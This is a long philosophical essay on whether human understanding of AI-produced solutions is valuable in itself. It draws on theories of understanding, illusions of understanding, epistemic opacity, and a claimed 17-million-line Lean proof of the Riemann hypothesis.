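# Living with AI-built solutions that no human understands, and whether understanding is valuable in itself

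## Two equally good futures, one of which nobody understands

Both ethics and epistemology, the study of knowledge, deal with the value of understanding. Almost everyone agrees that it is useful to understand how and why things work. A doctor who knows how a drug acts can guess which patients it will harm, and an engineer who knows how a bridge carries its load can tell which cracks are dangerous. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is also valuable in itself.

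For most of history the disagreement mattered little in practice, because people usually had to understand a thing, at least roughly, before they could make it work well. But doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it worked, and they still use lithium that way. AI is making such cases more common. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, many with proofs that a computer program can check. The program can establish that a proof is correct even if no human understands why the theorem holds.

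In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), Heidari and Mohseni, a computer scientist and a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, imagine the extreme case, an oracle that answers any question correctly but never gives its reasons. It supplies a vaccine against a new virus, or the structure of a protein that no one has imaged. They think people would use the answers, and should. But nobody in that world could explain why the vaccine works, and nobody could continue the research if the oracle went away.

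Those are two different complaints. Being stranded without the oracle is a serious danger, and it would be a good reason to want human understanding even if understanding had no value in itself. The subject here is the other complaint. Suppose the oracle is always available and never wrong. Is it still a pity that nobody can explain the vaccine?

### The comparison

In two imagined futures, AI systems create the medicines, the energy supply and the economic plans, so neither offers people the pride of having made these things themselves. People are equally healthy, safe and free. Institutions treat them equally fairly, and they have consented to the arrangements on the same terms. The systems are equally reliable and will stay that way.

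In the comprehensible future, humans collectively understand how and why the solutions work, though no single person needs to understand all of them. Understanding a solution here means grasping how its parts depend on one another well enough to explain it and to say what would change if something were different. In the incomprehensible future, people have the same solutions with the same results, but no human understands how or why they work.

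A woman comes to a clinic for the last drug in a treatment that will cure her kidney disease. She received the other two drugs a week earlier. In the comprehensible future, she asks her doctor why she had to wait. The doctor explains that she had to wait because the first two drugs, which stop her immune system from attacking the kidney, also shut down for several days the cells that the third drug acts on. The doctor knows only roughly how the third drug's chemistry works, but a colleague at the clinic knows it well.

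In the incomprehensible future she takes the same drugs on the same schedule. Her doctor has told her the odds of recovery, the likely side effects, and that patients in the trials who took the third drug early did not get better. So the doctor can predict what would happen without the delay, but when the woman asks why the delay matters, the doctor truthfully answers that nobody knows. She goes home cured, on the same tram. Engineers can confirm that the power station that runs the tram is safe, and economists can confirm that the plan that keeps her corner shop stocked beats the alternatives, but none of them can explain either one.

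The two futures must not differ in other ways that matter, so a few details need to be fixed. Nobody is hiding the explanation from the woman; if someone were, the wrong might lie in the secrecy. Not knowing doesn't make her more anxious, since otherwise the incomprehensible future would contain more fear. If people in the comprehensible future enjoy their insight, people in the incomprehensible future must get as much enjoyment from something else.

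Freedom is the hardest thing to hold equal between the two futures. Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons for wanting human understanding: it is valuable in itself, it lets a society find and correct failures, and it is part of a society's ability to govern itself. They argue that people cannot contest what they do not understand, so control without understanding falls short of self-determination. If they are right, people in the incomprehensible future are less free by definition, and it is incoherent to call the two futures equally free. One reply is that people can choose what their systems are for, compare the results and refuse what they dislike without knowing how the systems work. This reply is more convincing for a kidney drug than for an economic plan. For now, it is enough to assume that people in both futures choose the ends and can reject the means.

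### What "equally good" has to mean

Calling the two futures equally good can mislead, because the wording alone seems to imply that nothing of value is missing from the one nobody understands.

The trap is easier to see with some notation. Let R be the value of everything the two futures share, such as health, safety, fairness and enjoyment, and let U be any value that human understanding of the solutions has for its own sake. If we make the simplifying assumption that values add up, the comprehensible future is worth R + U and the incomprehensible one is worth R.

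"Equally good" could mean that the two futures are equal in every respect except understanding. Understanding could then have a lot of value in itself, a little, or none. "Equally good" could also mean equal overall, but then whoever set up the comparison has assumed, without argument, that understanding has no value of its own. This report uses the first meaning from here on, because only that one leaves anything to discuss.

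One could also make the futures equal overall by giving the incomprehensible one a little extra health, H, to make up for the missing understanding. The value of understanding, U, would then equal H. It is sensible to ask how much understanding is worth in terms of health, but the question assumes that understanding is worth something.

The stipulation also determines where to count the benefits of understanding. If insight helps an engineer prevent a blackout, the value of preventing it belongs in R, and the incomprehensible future must have an equally reliable grid. U includes only what understanding would be worth if it made no difference to anything else. Philosophers disagree about whether this is worth anything. Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure is good for its own sake, have to say that U is zero. The American philosopher William Frankena included understanding in a long list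 of things good in themselves, along with knowledge, wisdom, friendship, beauty and freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) reproduces the list. The list alone doesn't show that understanding is good in itself, and a hedonist can reply that everything on it is there because people enjoy it.

### Instrumental, final and intrinsic value

Some of the disagreement in this area comes from its slippery vocabulary. Instrumental value is the value a thing has because of what it leads to, as with money. Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gets from one to the other by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be met, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the answer has to be that something just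 is good, and that thing has final value.

Understanding can be a means or an end. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), a paper on designing AI systems that people can understand, describes an engineer who works out why an AI-written program fails so that she can repair it. Her understanding is a means to the repair. The same paper allows that people may also pursue understanding as an end, out of curiosity or to take part in an intellectual culture. The two are easy to confuse. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), a paper on AI-driven science, warns of theories that predict superbly but that no human mind can comprehend. Part of the worry is practical, since scientists would not know when such theories break. Another part is the loss of a human account of why the world is as it is, which better predictions would not make up for.

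Many writers use "intrinsic value" for any value that is not instrumental. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard objected in *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983) that this merges two contrasts. One is between final and instrumental value, which depends on whether people value a thing as an end or as a means. The other is between intrinsic value in the strict sense, which comes from a thing's own nature, and extrinsic value, which comes from its relations to something else.

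Her best-known example is a mink coat. People who want one would not swap it for a plastic parka, even a warmer one, so they value the coat as an end and not merely as a means of keeping warm. Yet its value still depends on many facts outside the coat, since nobody would value it if humans did not feel the cold and fur carried no prestige. The philosopher Shelly Kagan gives a similar example, the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. A chemically identical pen from the same shop would not have the same value.

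In *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, Langton (2007) thinks Korsgaard's scheme needs another category, because people can value a thing for its connection with something else they care about. For example, a man named Rudolph values his wedding ring because of his marriage. He doesn't value the ring for its own sake, but he doesn't value it as a tool either, since he isn't after its effects.

In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Miles Tucker rejects the examples. He argues that if the pen matters because of the good that Lincoln did with it, then its value derives from the value of something else, and final value cannot be derivative. He counts the pen and the coat as things of sentimental value. His argument succeeds against those examples if final value must be entirely underived, but a follower of Korsgaard might dispute that.

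Understanding is always of something. What the doctor understands about the three drugs depends on the drugs as well as on her, and if her account were false she would not understand them at all. So the value of her understanding may well be extrinsic in the strict sense, but if Korsgaard is right, it can still be final. When people ask whether understanding is "valuable in itself", they nearly always mean final value, and Heidari and Mohseni's "intrinsic" reason is best read that way. Someone who holds that understanding a vaccine is valuable because vaccines save lives, however, has made the value of that understanding depend on the value of the lives, and by Tucker's standard has not yet shown that it is good for its own sake.

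### Two early statements of the worry

Writers worried about something like the incomprehensible future long before anyone could have built it. E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) describes a humanity that lives underground, each person alone in a small room where buttons summon food, music, a bath or a bed. A single Machine runs everything. Its dead designers left full directions, and each of their successors has mastered a portion of them. But the better a man knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's, and Forster writes that there was "not one who understood the monster as a whole."

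The Machine then begins to break down. Odd sighs spoil the music, the bath water begins to stink, and people complain and then get used to it. One day the beds fail to appear. The committee in charge of the Mending Apparatus, which repairs the Machine, admits that the apparatus itself needs repair. As the light and air get worse, the authorities ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to learn the workings of the central power station, which is in France. Then the communication system fails everywhere at once, and people die by the hundred in the dark tunnels because nobody understands the Machine well enough to mend it. The story is an excellent warning about dependence, and it belongs entirely to the risk-based case, the argument that people need to understand the systems they rely on because otherwise they cannot detect, correct or survive their failures.

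Much in Forster's story would be wrong even if the Machine had kept running, but little of it concerns understanding. Well before the collapse, Kuno, the story's rebel, tells his mother that the Machine has robbed people of the sense of space and of touch, has blurred their relations with one another, and no longer does their will. Those are losses of experience, intimacy and freedom, and the two futures are equal in all three. Forster comes closest to mourning lost understanding for its own sake in a comic scene where a celebrated lecturer warns his audience against first-hand ideas. He urges them to study the French Revolution through ten intermediaries, each reporting what the one before him thought. Nothing has broken yet, and a reader still feels that these people have lost something. But they lack contact with the facts as much as a grasp of how things work.

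In the prologue to *The Human Condition*, which begins with the launch of the first artificial satellite the year before, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1958) turned to a different problem, a crisis she saw in the natural sciences. Physicists could demonstrate their truths in formulas and prove them by building things that worked, but could no longer put them into ordinary speech. She wrote that human beings might never be able to think and speak about "the things which nevertheless we are able to do", and might need machines to do their thinking and speaking for them.

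She warns that if know-how and thought have permanently separated, people will become the slaves of their know-how, at the mercy of every gadget they can make, however murderous. But she considers this danger uncertain and says the situation matters even apart from it. She argues that whatever people do, know or experience makes sense only to the extent that they can speak about it. People who live together find their lives meaningful because they can talk with and make sense to one another. On this view, a community that can act on the world but cannot discuss what it is doing has already lost something, even if all its machines work.

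Arendt's remark is therefore much closer than Forster's story to the comparison between the two futures, though not an exact match. The physicists of 1958 understood their equations in the sense used here, because they could explain them to one another and work out what would change if a quantity were different. Arendt complained that they could do so only in mathematics. The patient whose doctors have no explanation in any language is in a more extreme position than anyone she had in mind.

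Arendt's argument also doesn't establish that understanding has final value. She ties it to speech, and speech to a meaningful life in common, so she may value understanding much as Rudolph values his ring, for its connection with something else. A defender of the incomprehensible future could answer that its people still have plenty to talk about, such as which diseases to cure first, what to do with cheap energy, and how to live now that they are well. Arendt would have to show that such conversation loses its meaning when nobody taking part can explain how any of the solutions work.

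## What understanding is, and how it differs from knowing and predicting

A man's house burns down, and a reliable fire chief tells him that faulty wiring started the fire. The man now knows that his house burned down because of faulty wiring, but he doesn't understand why, because he can't see how wiring could set fire to anything. Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, borrows this case from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. He adds a similar one about a student who learns from a teacher that force equals mass times acceleration and writes it down correctly in an exam, but fails every question that asks her to apply it.

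The doctor in the incomprehensible future is in much the same position, since she knows that the delay matters but can't see how. Unlike the man, who could ask an electrician, she has no human expert who could explain it to her.

Philosophers usually distinguish knowing that something is so from understanding why it is so, and both from understanding a whole subject. Suppose a man whose house burned down knows that the wiring caused the fire. An electrician who inspected the ruins might understand why it did. If she also understands domestic wiring as a subject, she can explain why the house next door, with wiring just as old, is still standing.

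Grimm (2015), in *Understanding and Transparency*, argues that understanding one event and understanding a subject differ only in degree. He describes what a person understands as a map of variables, with an arrow wherever one depends on another. If someone's knee knocks a café table and spills a cup of coffee, the map has an arrow from the knee to the spill, but none from the café's music or the colour of the cup. A map of the US House of Representatives would have many more arrows, showing how members propose bills, form committees and choose leaders. In both cases, the person who understands grasps what depends on what. The question about the two futures concerns understanding in this same sense.

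Some philosophers would say that the man with the burned house understands something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes a dispute over a similar case from the philosopher Bradford Skow, in which someone knows that litmus paper turned red because it was in acid, but not how acid reddens it. Skow denies that this person understands why the paper turned red. Grimm thinks that such a strict standard would rule out most everyday understanding. People who chop onions think they understand why their eyes are watering, but few of them know the chemistry. Paulina Sliwa, another philosopher, holds that people in such cases have some understanding, though perhaps not a lot.

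Sliwa's answer seems the most sensible. The cook does know that the tears will stop when the chopping stops. By that standard, the doctor in the incomprehensible future also has a little understanding, because she knows that patients recover if they wait and not otherwise. But nobody in that future has any grasp of how waiting leads to recovery.

### What grasping adds

"Grasp" and "see" are metaphors, and several philosophers have tried to replace them with something one could test.

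The American philosopher James Woodward proposed that a person who understands something can answer questions of the form "what if things had been different?" Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, applies this idea to the spilled coffee. Someone who has only heard that a knock to the table caused the spill might be unable to say whether a harder knock would also have caused one, or whether the coffee would have spilled without a knock. In practice nearly everyone could say, from experience with tables and cups, but Grimm's point is that working out the answers takes some mental work beyond hearing about the cause.

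Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, gives a longer list in her paper "Understanding Why" (2016). She describes understanding as a kind of cognitive control. A person could accept on a friend's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, and still have only a dim sense of how the second thought supports the first. To understand why something is true, she would need to be able to do things with the connection. If p is the fact and q is the reason for it, then the abilities, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* sets out from an earlier version of Hills's account, are these:

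- to follow someone else's explanation of why p;
- to explain why p in her own words;
- to infer p, or that p is likely, from q;
- to make the matching inference in a similar case, from a slightly different reason q′ to a slightly different fact p′;
- to come up with q as the explanation when told only p;
- to come up with q′ when told only p′.

Hills allows that people can have these abilities to a greater or lesser degree, and that some cases may call for others as well.

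The Dutch philosopher of science Henk de Regt and the physicist and philosopher Dennis Dieks suggested in 2005 that scientists find a theory intelligible when they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing an exact calculation. For example, one theory holds that a gas consists of tiny particles in constant motion. If you heat a gas in a sealed container, the particles move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises. A physicist can see this before writing down an equation. Someone who can only put numbers into the equation will get the right pressure but, by this standard, doesn't yet understand the theory.

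### A perfect chess database

A chess endgame database is a good case for these tests because it is perfect within its limits. To build one, programmers list every possible position with a handful of pieces, mark the checkmates, and work backwards one move at a time until every position has a result and a best move. Complete databases exist for all positions with seven pieces or fewer, but they contain no reasons for the results or moves.

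Suppose White has a king on e5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has only a king, on e7. The kings face each other with one empty square between them. White wins if it is Black's turn, but the game is a draw if it is White's. A beginner with the database on her phone can look up both results and play either side perfectly, but a club player knows why the turn matters. Neither king may step next to the other, so whoever has to move must give way, and if that is Black, the white king gets past and clears a path for the pawn to become a queen.

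If all three pieces are shifted to the edge of the board in the same arrangement, with Black to move, the beginner has to look up the result. The club player can say without checking that White no longer wins, because the pawn is heading for a corner and White can't drive the black king out of that corner.

But she can look it up, which is a problem for Woodward's test. If looking things up counts, the beginner can answer every what-if question that the database covers, and more reliably than the club player can. People in the incomprehensible future could likewise find out from an AI system what would happen if they doubled a dose. The test separates the two futures only if people have to work out the answers from what they themselves grasp. Grimm reads it that way. On his account, someone who understands a system can anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others, which the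 beginner can't do without looking it up.

She does worse on Hills's list. The database gives her results for any number of positions, such as that White wins when Black has to move, but it never gives a reason, such as that the black king must give way. She might well follow the club player's explanation if he offered it. Until then she can't explain the result in her own words, and she has no reason that she could apply to the position at the edge of the board.

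De Regt's test has to be extended slightly to cover chess, which isn't a scientific theory. But the rules of chess are something like a theory, and the result in each position is a consequence of them. The club player sees this particular consequence at a glance, while the beginner has only the exact calculation, which a computer did in advance for every case.

The club player's advantage over the beginner disappears in some more complex positions. In some seven-piece positions, the quickest forced mate takes more than five hundred moves, and grandmasters who play through the solution can't say what most of the moves are for. They are no better off than the beginner there, although the database is as reliable in those positions as in the simple one.

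*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what it would mean for an AI system to understand something, uses a similar contrast to distinguish accuracy from understanding. One imaginary program predicts how far an object falls by looking up past observations in a table. Another uses Newton's formula, d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is time. The formula ignores air resistance, so on one test it gets only 76% of the answers right, against 83% for the table. Someone who thinks understanding consists in good performance has to prefer the table, while someone who thinks it depends on what is inside the system will prefer the formula, because it represents how distance depends on time. Chen and colleagues don't take sides, but their example makes it hard to treat the higher score as decisive, since a longer table would raise the score without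 representing that dependence any better.

### Whether understanding has to be true

The formula for falling objects is, strictly speaking, false of any object that falls through air. Can something false give people understanding?

Most philosophers think that you can't understand why a single event happened if your explanation of it is false. If a man believes that an arsonist burned his house down, but the wiring caused the fire, he doesn't understand why it burned, however coherent his explanation is.

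Understanding a whole subject is a harder case. The American philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that people can understand a subject to some degree even when beliefs at the centre of their view are false. Elgin says that a seven-year-old who thinks humans descended from apes has some grasp of evolution, although strictly humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape. Copernicus wrongly thought that the Earth's orbit was a circle rather than an ellipse, but his theory was still a major advance in understanding over the one it replaced. Elgin also points to idealisations, the deliberate simplifications that scientists use all the time, such as the ideal gas law.

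Requiring every belief about a subject to be true would be too strict, since one small mistake would then strip an expert of her understanding. Jonathan Kvanvig, who did much to revive interest in understanding, requires only that the central beliefs be true. This rules out coherent delusions, but it also implies that Copernicus did not understand the motion of the planets. Kvanvig also still needs to explain which beliefs are central.

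Pritchard answers Elgin differently, arguing that a physicist who uses the ideal gas law doesn't believe that any gas is ideal. She uses the law as a helpful fiction, so she need not have any false beliefs. This answer works well for idealisations, but it doesn't help with Copernicus, who believed what he wrote, or with the child.

Michael Strevens, a philosopher of science, explains why the fictions work. The ideal gas law falsely sets the long-range forces between molecules to zero, but it still gets right what matters, because those forces make no real difference to the behaviour it explains. Something similar could be said for Copernicus, who was wrong about the shape of the Earth's orbit but right that the Earth goes round the Sun.

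If Strevens is right, people in the comprehensible future can accept simplified explanations, as when the woman's doctor tells her that the first two drugs "shut down" certain cells, provided the simplification is right about what makes the difference. Elgin's more generous view wouldn't help the incomprehensible future much either. Her examples all improve on what people believed before, and a comforting story with no bearing on how the drugs work would not.

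### Whether understanding is a kind of knowledge

Aristotle held that to understand a thing is to know its cause. Grimm defends a modern version in which understanding means knowing how things depend on one another, and this knowledge is closer to know-how than to knowing a list of facts. That explains why the man with the burned house can have the right fact and still lack understanding.

Opponents argue that luck affects understanding and knowledge differently. Suppose the man asks about the fire in a town full of people with plausible but mistaken theories, and happens to ask the only person who has it right, who explains it to him. Pritchard and Hills say that he then understands why his house burned down but doesn't know it, because he could so easily have asked someone else. Kvanvig imagines a reader whose dyslexia miraculously turns the errors in a bad history book into truths, and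 says that even this reader could come to understand the history. Grimm finds that incredible, because it would mean that a person duped into trusting animal entrails could understand the world by reading them, as long as the readings happened to be right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, studies of how people judge such cases give only mixed support to the idea that understanding can be lucky.

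The dispute affects how we should describe the incomprehensible future. If Grimm is right, people there know less than people in the comprehensible future because they lack one kind of knowledge, but if Pritchard is right, they might know just as much. On both views, they can have the kind of knowledge the fire chief could give the man, and far more of it.

### Feeling that one understands

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski claims that people cannot understand something without understanding that they understand it. If so, they could check whether they understand by reflecting. J. D. Trout, a philosopher of science, objects that history is full of people who were sure they had seen a connection that did not exist. Trout's examples, as Grimm reports them, include the supposed links between black bile and melancholy and between people's star signs and their fortunes. Believing in these links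 must have felt exactly like understanding.

De Regt therefore separates the feeling of understanding from understanding itself, and holds that a person can have either without the other. For example, a physicist might give a correct explanation without any feeling of understanding, while a conspiracy theorist might feel that a mistaken theory makes sense of everything.

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil measured the gap in 2002, using a method described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the same effect. They taught people to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale. Project Syndicate's *Is Ignorance Bliss?* describes a 7 as a perfectly detailed mental blueprint and a 1 as little more than a vague image. The participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. Then they wrote a step-by-step causal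 explanation of four of them, answered a question that they could get right only if they understood the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated themselves again.

Their ratings fell, an effect Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as the names of capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers also found it in experts and children.

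The participants may have been overconfident, or they may have taken "how does it work?" to mean something easier. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce what it does. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know which button to press and doesn't care about radio waves. This confusion would explain part of the fall in the ratings, but it wouldn't make the illusion harmless, because people who can use everything around them may easily come to feel that they understand it.

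People can also feel that they understand something because others do. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe an experiment in which online participants rated their own understanding of a phenomenon higher after learning that scientists understood it well, though they had learned nothing about how it worked. Other studies found that people who search the internet for explanations mistake what they can look up for what they know, and that students who answer test questions with AI help overestimate their own knowledge.

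Messeri, an anthropologist at Yale, and Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, argue that scientists who rely on AI can make the same mistake. A researcher whose model predicts a phenomenon with 97% accuracy may come to believe that she understands it, although the model may work nothing like the process that produced the data. They also describe two other illusions. Researchers may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only the ones that suit AI tools, and they may think the tools have no point of view when the tools reflect the views of their makers and training data. The paper doesn't measure how common these illusions are among scientists. It applies findings about the general public to them, which seems fair, since some experts also made the mistake in the earlier experiments.

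Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, think that mathematical models make the problem worse, because precise and successful predictions give scientists the impression that they have found the cause. One of their examples is from the 1690s, when someone asked Isaac Newton which was most likely: at least one six with six dice, at least two with twelve, or at least three with eighteen. Newton calculated correctly that it was the first, with a chance of about 67%, against 62% and 60% for the others. He also offered a reason in words, which was that a player who needs one six wins whenever he throws a six, whereas a player who needs two can throw a six and still win nothing.

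The same reasoning would apply just as well to four-sided dice, with one chosen face in place of the six, but there the order reverses and the player with six dice has the worst chance of the three. Newton had the right answer and presumably felt he had explained it, but his plausible argument would have failed Woodward's test.

Shiffrin and colleagues suggest that nearly all scientific understanding is partly illusory, since deeper questions always remain. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies that explanations are always incomplete, and that scientists who treat them as provisional need not be under any illusion. Complete understanding would take something like Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows every variable and condition in a system. That seems right, and it means that people in the comprehensible future can understand a solution without understanding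 it completely. The woman's doctor knows only roughly how the third drug's chemistry works, but as long as she is aware of that, her partial understanding is real.

AI systems can now also supply text that looks like an explanation. Many write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the products built on them often show users a summary of these steps. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that people treat such text as an account of how the system reached its answer, though it doesn't always match what the system did. They cite earlier work suggesting that even an explanation with random content can make people trust an AI system more. They don't test their argument with an experiment, but it fits Rozenblit and Keil's finding that people seldom notice they can't explain something until someone asks them to.

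### What people in the incomprehensible future still have

People in the incomprehensible future can therefore know a great deal, and their doctors can predict as well as doctors in the comprehensible future.

They may also feel that they understand. A direct question, like the woman's about the delay, would dispel the feeling, but most people usually won't ask one, and they will have devices they can operate and fluent summaries they can read. The feeling could easily be as common in that future as in the other one, and anyone who values understanding only for the satisfaction it brings would then find nothing missing.

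The woman's doctors in the two futures differ when a patient arrives who is already taking another drug that suppresses the immune system. The doctor in the comprehensible future can work out that this drug, too, might shut down the cells that the third drug acts on, and that the patient may need to stop taking it and wait. The doctor in the incomprehensible future asks the AI system, which gives her the same advice, and she passes it on just as quickly.

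## Ways in which a solution can be beyond human understanding

When a doctor says that nobody knows why a treatment works, several things could be true. A company might know and be keeping it secret, in which case the doctor is mistaken. The explanation might run to thousands of pages that no one has read, or depend on an idea that no biologist has had yet. Or human brains might be unable to understand it, however long people work on it. A court order would make the company disclose what it knows, but it would not help people understand an explanation that is too complex for human brains.

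### Opaque to whom, and when

Much of the vocabulary here comes from a 2009 paper on computer simulation by the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. In a weather simulation, these elements are the steps that affect whether the forecast is right. A process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to a person if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of these elements.

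Both definitions are relative to a knower. Long division is opaque to a child who hasn't learned the method, but not to her teacher. Ordinary opacity also depends on the time, since the child may learn the method next year. Humphreys's definition of essential opacity doesn't include a time, but it depends on X's nature, which can change if people find ways to extend their minds. X can also be a group. Hundreds of engineers may between them know every step of a process that is opaque to each of them, so one person's failure to understand a solution is no evidence that it is beyond human understanding.

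Opacity and a lack of understanding can occur separately. A student can check every line of a proof and still have no idea why the theorem holds. People can also understand the result of a process they can't follow. Suppose a computer adds the whole numbers from 1 to a trillion, one at a time. No human could follow every addition, so the process is essentially opaque to us. But anyone can pair the first number with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on, and see why the total is what it is: there are half a trillion pairs, each adding up to a trillion and one. So showing that no human could follow the process that produced a result doesn't prove that the result is beyond human understanding.

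### Secrecy, length, missing ideas and the limits of the mind

Secrecy is the easiest cause to diagnose. If outsiders can explain a solution soon after they get the files, secrecy was the problem. Secrecy can also be only part of the problem, since a company might publish a solution in full and still hide how its system found it. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, complains that AI tools reveal little about how they solve problems, particularly when companies keep a model's workings secret.

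Some solutions have too many steps for one person to work through, even though a trained person could follow each step. A specialist can explain any page of such a solution, and it helps to divide the work among more people or find a shorter version.

When people can't understand a solution because they lack an idea, adding more readers may not help, and people usually recognise the missing idea only once somebody has found it. In 1799 the Italian mathematician Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument that no general formula like the quadratic formula can solve equations of the fifth degree. Most mathematicians ignored it. Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages in 1824, and a few years later Évariste Galois studied the ways one can shuffle an equation's solutions, which explained why such formulas exist only up to the fourth degree. Undergraduates now learn this in a term. Ruffini's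 readers were as clever as those undergraduates and had his book, but they didn't have Galois's idea.

Sometimes a solution is too long for humans to follow only because an idea is missing. The American logician George Boolos gave an example in his 1987 paper "A Curious Inference". His conclusion can be derived from his premises in about a page by reasoning about properties as well as individual objects. The derivation is also possible in principle in a more basic logic that doesn't allow reasoning about properties, but it would need more symbols than the universe has room for. Someone who knew only the basic logic might reasonably but wrongly decide that no human could ever see why the conclusion follows.

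The linguist Noam Chomsky illustrates the last cause with rats. A rat can learn to turn right at every second junction in a maze, but no amount of training will teach it to turn right at the prime-numbered ones. Humans are animals too, he argues, so there are probably questions we are just as badly equipped to answer. The philosopher Colin McGinn called this cognitive closure, and thought the link between brain and consciousness was an example.

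It would be odd if humans had no such limits, but the argument doesn't establish where they are. Unlike rats, people can also write things down, teach each other, and define new concepts in terms of old ones, as Galois did. Evidence of a real limit would therefore have to be much stronger than a few years of failure, which any of the causes could produce. Stronger evidence would be that many people with full access, plenty of time, and AI tutors working hard to find simpler explanations still couldn't predict the effect of changing a small part of the solution. Even then, one good new definition might be all someone needs to understand it. A proof that no short explanation exists, like the one for Boolos's example, only covers explanations that use a fixed set of concepts.

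### A proof in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI system, Claude. The hypothesis is that the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, has all its zeros on a single line in the complex plane, apart from the well-understood ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from the expected number.

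Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for proofs, but no readable paper. He first said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this figure was a joke and that the real one was about 60,000.

A proof in Lean states every definition and inference in enough detail that a small program, the kernel, can check whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. This is like checking that every move in a recorded chess game was legal, which doesn't explain why the players chose those moves.

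Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posted four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean, as Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts. The people who develop Lean and its main library, Mathlib, used them as their criteria and certified the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives their answers:

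1. *Is the formal statement correct?* It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and in number theory had gone over it carefully.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. *Does it prove that statement, rather than something that merely looks like it?* Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched exactly.
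4. *Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean?* Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several independent checkers in different programming languages. Two of the checkers come with a proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes a separate check he ran at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and lemmas without finding an error.

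Software could not answer Buzzard's first question. As Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out, a person has to read the twenty-odd lines that state the theorems and decide whether they mean what mathematicians mean. If that person missed a mistake, the proof could be valid but prove something else. The risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis itself, because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal statement of it the year before, when there was no proof that the statement could have been written to fit. So people understand what Alpöge proved, and they have excellent reasons to believe it.

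### What people have understood so far

One person reading eight hours a day, seven days a week, at five seconds a line, could finish the whole release in about eight years. Doing so would have little point, because she would mostly confirm what the checkers had established in a day.

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems. An edition for human readers has about 300,000 lines, and a compact one has about 76,000. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted the compact edition, which would take about two weeks to read at the same speed. Much of the original length was unrelated to the difficulty of the theorem. Alpöge had suspected this, writing "I bet most is unnecessary in the end" in the post that Landymore quotes.

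Number theorists can already follow the outline of the argument. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into one hard estimate and two steps that number theorists understand well. The estimate limits how far certain weighted counts of primes can rise above their expected values over long stretches of the number line. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would push those counts past that limit, so there can't be one. Any zero to the left would have a mirror image on the right, so there can't be one there either.

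The reason the ceiling holds remains obscure. The proof establishes it partly through long chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For primes up to x, a chain has about √x links, or about a thousand for primes up to a million.

Rubinstein is trying to explain this part in the language of classical number theory. His guide, written with Claude and two other AI systems, grew from 164 pages the day after the release to 265 a day later. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It then reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses and works out the simplest case in full, but it doesn't prove any of the thirteen outright. A reader can see how the theorem would follow from them but has to rely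 on the Lean code for the rest.

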